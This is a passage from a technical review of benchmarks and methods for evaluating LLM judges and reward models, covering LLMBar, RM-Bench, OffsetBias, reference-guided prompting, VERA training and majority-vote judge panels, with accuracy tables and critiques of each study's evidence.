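Wen and colleagues measured judges by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders the answers correctly, 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if the order is reversed. Given the checklist, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 and people 0.755. If there were no ties, those scores would mean that they got about 80% and 88% of the comparisons right. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, and the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 reached about 0.4. Reasoning helped. GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 with its thinking mode off.

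Judges did worse without the checklist, and every specialized reward model scored below 0.2. The table compares four judges on this harder version, on LLMBar, and on a practical task in which each judge picked the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. The last column shows the average share of constraints that the chosen answers met.

| Judge | LLMBar Adversarial | IF-RewardBench, no checklist | Constraints met by its picks |
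|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 85.7% |

LLMBar barely distinguishes the first three judges and ranks GPT-5-mini last, although GPT-5-mini made the best picks. Across 15 judges, Wen and colleagues found that IF-RewardBench predicted the quality of the picks significantly better than LLMBar and the other benchmarks did. Part of that advantage arose because they graded the picks with the same kind of checklist they had used to build IF-RewardBench. The choice of judge also made only a modest difference on this task, with about six points between the best and worst of the 15.

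Some judges still scored worse than chance on items where the system prompt and the user's request conflicted. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, but most judges preferred the answer that obeyed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474 and GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.211.

### Polish against substance

Research on judge bias kept using pairs in which the worse answer looks better, a feature the two newer benchmarks dropped. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests much the same thing as LLMBar, whether polish outweighs substance, but it cites LLMBar only in passing and uses neither its pairs nor its method of building them.

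RM-Bench separates the effect of style more cleanly than LLMBar does. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In one example, the wrong answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement, not superposition. Every version of the right answer is compared with every version of the wrong one, and in three of the nine comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork's 8B reward model, the best overall, scored 74.7% when the styles matched but 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Because the content stays the same, style must account for the difference. An LLMBar score alone can't show whether a judge failed to detect the error or detected it but still chose the more polished answer.

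The grid also shows the opposite bias in SOLAR-10.7B, which seems to favor plain answers. It scored 69.4% when the wrong answer was fancier and only 57.5% when the right answer was. On Neighbor, this preference would raise a model's score, as it apparently did for the small Qwen model on RewardBench.

### Reusing the pairs and the recipe

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, relied on LLMBar much more heavily. They ran six judges on LLMBar and other test sets, studied the errors, guessed at the causes, and kept a guess if most judges failed on further examples of the same kind. They ended up with six biases:

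- preferring longer answers
- trusting specific details such as figures and citations
- accepting invented content when the instruction lacks its input, such as a request to summarize a missing text
- preferring a continuation of the supplied text to the task requested
- preferring an answer to a question inside the supplied text over an answer to the main instruction
- favoring familiar facts over what the instruction asked for

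EvalBiasBench has 80 test items covering six biases. GPT-4o scored 86.9% overall but only 50% on the 13 items with missing input. With so few items per bias, the benchmark is better for spotting severe weaknesses than for ranking judges.

LLMBar also helped Park and colleagues separate length bias from the other biases they tested. Accuracy on LLMBar's pairs dropped once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one, so they kept the lengths within that ratio in every category except the one for length bias.

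OffsetBias reused LLMBar's GPTInst method to make training data, but had GPT-4 write the off-topic answers as well as the altered instructions. The preferred answers came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. This method produced 3,062 of the 8,504 examples in the OffsetBias dataset. The rest pair a good answer with one that contains a deliberate error.

Training a Llama-3-8B judge with these examples raised its accuracy from 73.4% to 91.8% on GPTInst and from 64.2% to 81.0% on Neighbor. When Park and colleagues left out the off-topic examples, accuracy on LLMBar as a whole fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but accuracy on two other test sets changed by less than half a point. Training on LLMBar's kind of problem thus mainly improved accuracy on LLMBar. These results strengthen the suspicion that the off-topic pairs in OffsetBias helped Skywork's reward models on RewardBench. They also show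 that training on pairs written by GPT-4 improves accuracy on Neighbor's retrieved pairs.

### Does comparing answers make bias worse?

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) used LLMBar's 319 Adversarial pairs, unchanged, to test the hypothesis that seeing two answers side by side draws a judge's attention to surface qualities. The judge compared the answers directly in one condition and rated each alone in the other, where the higher rating won. For LLMBar, the rating was an average of the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. MT-Bench served as the non-adversarial test.

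| Judge | Adversarial, rated alone | Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, rated alone | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Rating the answers separately worked better than comparing them on the misleading pairs, but worse on ordinary ones. Ties, which whole-number ratings produce easily, may explain part of the gap on MT-Bench. But comparison still scored 4 to 12 points higher on RewardBench's Chat pairs, which have no ties.

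The adversarial half of the result is weaker than it looks, because Zeng and colleagues filtered the pairs with ChatGPT judges that compared answers side by side. The filter was designed to leave pairs that are hard for a GPT-3.5 judge that compares answers, but not necessarily for one that rates each answer separately. The 16-point gap for GPT-3.5 is therefore poor evidence that comparison causes bias. The gaps for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 are better evidence, though those models may share some of ChatGPT's mistakes. GPT-4o's gap is six pairs out of 319 and could be chance.

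Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described weaknesses of the answer it went on to prefer. Their printed example illustrates this poorly, because the judge's choice is at least defensible. The task is to write a witty headline summarizing a study that found spinach increases intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" over a headline asking whether spinach is brain food or just another leafy green. The second headline is labeled as the better answer, but the first is witty and reports the finding.

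As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues had the judge critique each answer separately, then compare the two answers using both critiques. On the Adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4's from 78% to 81%, while GPT-4o judged just one more pair correctly.

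## LLMBar re-run on newer judges

Researchers have tested many newer judges on LLMBar's pairs. The results bear on four of the 2023 conclusions: weak judges score near or below chance on the Adversarial set, the best judge trails human experts, prompts matter, and asking a judge to reason first doesn't help.

### Which scores can be compared

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the Adversarial set with the plain prompt and 82.8% with the best prompt, if the four subsets count equally. If every pair counts equally, the scores are 71.2% and 84.5%.

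The largest re-run is in *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The same two lead researchers followed it with a study of reference answers, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The scores in both papers are consistent with weighting every pair equally, so they should be compared with 71.2% and 84.5%. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) weighted the subsets equally, so its scores should be compared with 73.1% and 82.8%. All three studies showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, as in the original 2023 tests.

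The results of two other studies fit neither scale. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which is 92% LLMBar. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports the errors of a five-judge majority vote on all 419 LLMBar pairs, with each pair shown in only one order.

### Weak and strong judges

Liu and colleagues first gave 38 models the same base prompt, adapted from LLMBar. It asks for a verdict without an explanation and includes rules against common biases, so it resembles the 2023 "Rules" prompt more than the plain one. The table shows ten of the models.

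| Judge | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 49.5% |

The first conclusion still holds for weak models. Of the 25 open models, 12 scored below 50% on the Adversarial set. But by late 2024 the best open model, Llama-3.1-405B with a one-step prompt, came within two points of GPT-4's best result from 2023.

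Llama-2-7B beats the ten times larger Llama-2-70B by 17 points on the Adversarial set. But it also scores below 50% on the Natural set, where the larger model scores 80%, so it isn't the better judge. The small model is probably guessing or choosing by position, while the large one can judge ordinary pairs but gets the misleading ones wrong. A score near 50% on the Adversarial set therefore means little without the Natural score.

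The gap between the best judges and people has narrowed. GPT-4o scored 84.5% with the base prompt, matching GPT-4's best score in 2023, which used rules, metrics and a reference answer. o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored 88.6%, about six points below the 95% agreement between human experts. The human figure comes from a small sample, so it no longer clearly separates people from the best judges.

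Later scores are not much higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored just under 89% in Wen and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Debatable labels, such as the one on the nickname item, may keep strong judges from scoring 100%. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Prompts, on 25 models instead of five

Liu and colleagues object that the 2023 experiment compared prompting strategies on only five models, so the gains might not carry over to others. They paired each of 25 open models with each of 15 judging methods, making 375 judges. Each judged both LLMBar sets, as well as 200 comparisons from MT-Bench and 411 from InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to detailed requirements. The table shows results for eight of the methods, averaged over the 25 models.

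| Method | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique each answer, then compare | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% |
| Metrics and reference | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| Metrics | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| Swap | 75.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| Explanation first | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% |
| Base prompt | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
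| Compare aspect by aspect | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

Among LLMBar's own strategies, the combination of metrics and reference again did best, scoring nearly five points above the base prompt on the Adversarial set. "Swap" also behaved as it had in 2023, making judges far more consistent across the two orders but raising accuracy by less than a point. Jeong and colleagues' method, in the first row, did better still on the Adversarial pairs, which they had used to develop it.

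The gains were mostly limited to LLMBar. Using metrics and a reference together slightly lowered accuracy on MT-Bench and made no significant difference on InstruSum. Comparing the answers aspect by aspect produced the best average on Natural and MT-Bench but nearly the worst on the Adversarial set. It likely did poorly there because a polished off-topic answer loses on only one aspect and can win on the others, such as clarity and detail.

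Liu and colleagues also tried the judging prompts of three popular chatbot benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on the Adversarial set was 84.5% with LLMBar's base prompt, 78.8% with Arena-Hard's prompt, 75.5% with WildBench's and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's. On MT-Bench, the base prompt scored 79.8%, while the other three scored 83% to 84%. LLMBar's prompt tells the judge to apply the standard that LLMBar's labels follow, which MT-Bench's annotators did not always share, so it isn't better on every benchmark. Because one model's accuracy varied by 14 points across prompts, an LLMBar score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

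All 25 models did better on the Adversarial set with at least one of the 14 alternative methods than with the base prompt. The gains from each model's best method ranged from 0.2 points for Llama-2-7B to 18.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, though picking the best of 14 exaggerates them. Liu and colleagues conclude from a moderate correlation (−0.46) that less capable models tend to gain more. But on the Adversarial set, the largest gains were among models of middling capability. Llama-3.1-405B gained 4.7 points, and several of the weakest models gained about as little or less.

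The objection to using five models is methodologically fair. The ten strongest models and the ten weakest ranked the 15 methods somewhat differently (a rank correlation of 0.81). Separate critiques worked best for weak models, while metrics plus reference worked best for strong ones. Still, the larger experiment mostly confirmed the 2023 results. Liu and colleagues stress that the critique method drops from first place to seventh when they score each method with the model that suits it best. But only 1.1 points separate the top seven methods, and each score relies on a single model per dataset, which is weaker evidence than the five models they criticized.

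Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested a strategy close to "Metrics". Their judge first writes criteria for each request, such as accuracy or consistent formatting, and then evaluates the answers against them. On Chat Hard, the results depended heavily on the model.

| Judge | Baseline prompt | Fixed criteria | Self-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
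| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.9% | 67.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.8% | 65.6% | 85.7% |

They say the improvement holds across models, but two of the four did worse on Chat Hard than with the baseline prompt. The 20-point jump for GPT-4o-mini puts it above GPT-4o and is so far out of line with the other results that the test needs to be repeated. In one of their worked examples, the question is how many ounces are in a pint, and the judge prefers the answer that adds the British pint. That is a reasonable preference, but under LLMBar's rules a judge should penalize answers that go beyond the instruction.

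### Reference answers

In 2023, each judge wrote its own reference answer before comparing the candidates. Shi and colleagues tested whether better references would help more by giving 11 open models references written by GPT-4o. With LLMBar's prompt, GPT-4o's references did not help more than the judges' own. The judges averaged 61.7% on the Adversarial set without a reference, 66.7% with their own and 66.3% with GPT-4o's.

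The wording of the prompt made more difference. Shi and colleagues wrote a new prompt, RefEval, that tells the judge to check facts against the reference, see how closely each answer matches it, and count extra content against an answer. This raised the average to 74.9%.

About half of that 13-point gain doesn't come from references, because a similar prompt without a reference scored 67.8%. Both new prompts tell the judge to prefer brief answers unless the instruction asks for an explanation. That rule suits LLMBar, where the rejected answer is often longer. On MT-Bench, the prompt without a reference scored 70.9%, while LLMBar's base prompt scored 74.6%.

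An earlier method, RevisEval, adapted the reference to the answers being compared. Shi and colleagues instead kept one fixed reference per instruction, which is simpler when a judge has to rank many answers during training.

The next table gives Adversarial scores for individual judges. The base-prompt scores for the two open models come from the same group's earlier study.

| Judge | LLMBar's base prompt | New prompt, no reference | RefEval, GPT-4o references | RefEval, some references edited |
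|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 67.7% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |

References help the weaker judges most. Models with nine billion parameters or fewer averaged 56.8% with the base prompt and 72.7% with RefEval. The benefit for GPT-4o is less certain because the paper lists its RefEval score as 86.8% in one table and 88.9% in another, a difference larger than the gain from editing the references.

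A researcher revised the references for 23 of the 319 pairs, seeing the instruction but not the answers or the label. Shi and colleagues had picked those pairs at random from the ones GPT-4o had misjudged, so GPT-4o's score could rise much more than it could fall. The other three judges provide better evidence because nobody selected the pairs based on those judges' mistakes. Each gained about 12 correct verdicts out of 638.

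Poor references add little. Over LLMBar, MT-Bench and InstruSum, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. In their discussion of this experiment, Shi and colleagues give the score without a reference as 80.3%, which is the model's score on the Adversarial set alone and makes the weak references look more useful than they were.

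Better judging also improved training. Shi and colleagues had Llama-3-8B rank its own answers and then trained it on the rankings. The model scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat ability, when references from DeepSeek-V3 guided the ranking, and 67.5% without them.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The 2023 finding that explanations don't help has held up well for ordinary chat models. Across the 25 models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, writing an explanation first changed accuracy on the Adversarial set from 53.5% to 53.6%. Averaged over all four datasets, it did slight but statistically significant harm. A majority vote over nine explanations gave 54.1%. A debate between several roles played by the same model gave 53.9% after one round and 53.4% after two. The debating judges also changed their verdicts much more often when the answers swapped order.

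These averages hide differences between models. In Shi and colleagues' study, explaining first lowered the Adversarial average from 56.8% to 53.5% for models of nine billion parameters or fewer, but raised it from 73.5% to 77.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. Size alone doesn't account for the difference, because GPT-4o's score fell by one point, and GPT-4's had fallen by four in 2023.

With the base prompt, o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, had the highest Adversarial score of the 38 models. It scored four points above GPT-4o, a margin of about 13 pairs, but five points below it on the Natural set. The two models also differ in more than their use of reasoning. On JudgeBench, o3-mini's results improved as its reasoning effort increased, so it is plausible that training a model to reason helps it judge. Settling this for LLMBar would require running the same model on these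 pairs with its reasoning turned on and off.

### Training small judges

Xu and colleagues, at Penn State and Amazon, tried to improve small judges through training instead of prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 100,000 judgments from the JudgeLM dataset. They then updated the judges in five rounds on 31,340 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers.

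Their method, VERA, estimates from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is likely to be right. For each possible verdict c, they take the activations h just before the model answers and compute

v_c = mean(h | verdict c, correct) − mean(h | verdict c, wrong)

A new judgment with verdict c gets a high reliability score if its activations point in the same direction as v_c. Each training update corrects wrong verdicts more strongly when their reliability score is low. Training also repeats examples where the score and the outcome disagreed, such as a wrong verdict with a high score.

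| Training | 8B judge, Adversarial | 14B judge, Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM only | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| JudgeLM, then DPO on Chatbot Arena | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| JudgeLM, then VERA on Chatbot Arena | 65.0% | 70.2% |

The larger judge gains 13 points, far more than the variation between the three training runs. Both judges still score below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached with the plain prompt in 2023, but they are much smaller and answer with a single token, without reasoning.

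It is less clear that the reliability score caused the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a judge trained on the same Chatbot Arena data by ordinary supervised methods, or a score for Qwen3 before any of this training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the results which part of the method produced the improvement.

The training also lowered the judges' accuracy on the Safety section of RewardBench 2. The 14B judge fell from 81.1% to 57.3%, and the 8B judge fell by 31 points. On Focus, which uses LLMBar's method, the 14B judge rose from 79.9% to 89.8%. A developer who chose the judge by its LLMBar score would have missed the drop in Safety. A short round of extra training on selected examples recovered much of this loss but lowered results on MT-Bench by one or two points.

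### When several judges agree on the wrong answer

Developers often take a majority vote among several judges. Ba and colleagues tested this with five open models: OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-30B, Llama 4 Scout, Granite 4.1 30B and a 70B Llama 3 variant. Each model judged all 419 LLMBar pairs under six conditions, one for each combination of two answer orders and three sets of instructions (standard instructions, strict instructions, and instructions to check the evidence first). The judges replied with one letter and no written reasoning.

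With the original order and standard instructions, the majority picked the wrong answer on 37.1% of the pairs. The same five models were wrong on 21.0% of 200 pairs from LLMEval², one of the collections behind LLMBar's Natural set. The 37.1% covers both the Natural and Adversarial sets, so the panel's error rate on the Adversarial pairs alone is probably higher.

Ba and colleagues wanted to predict which verdicts were wrong without using the correct labels. Their risk score combines three measures: how evenly the panel is split (U), how far individual judges depart from what the rest of the panel would predict (C), and how much the verdicts shift when the order or instructions change (S). They convert each measure to a percentile z between 0 and 1 and compute

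risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

On one LLMBar item, three of the five judges chose the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gave a risk of 0.794, high enough to send the item to a person.

Keeping only the lowest-risk half of the verdicts reduced the error rate on LLMBar from 37.1% to 23.8%. The best of four simpler measures reduced it to 26.5%. Each test split had only 83 pairs, so the two methods differ by about one pair per split.

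On LLMBar items where the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, the score ranked wrong verdicts above right ones 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. These are the items where the score would be most useful. When a misleading answer convinces most of the panel, the judges' behavior gives little sign of the error, and adding more judges with the same weakness won't fix that.
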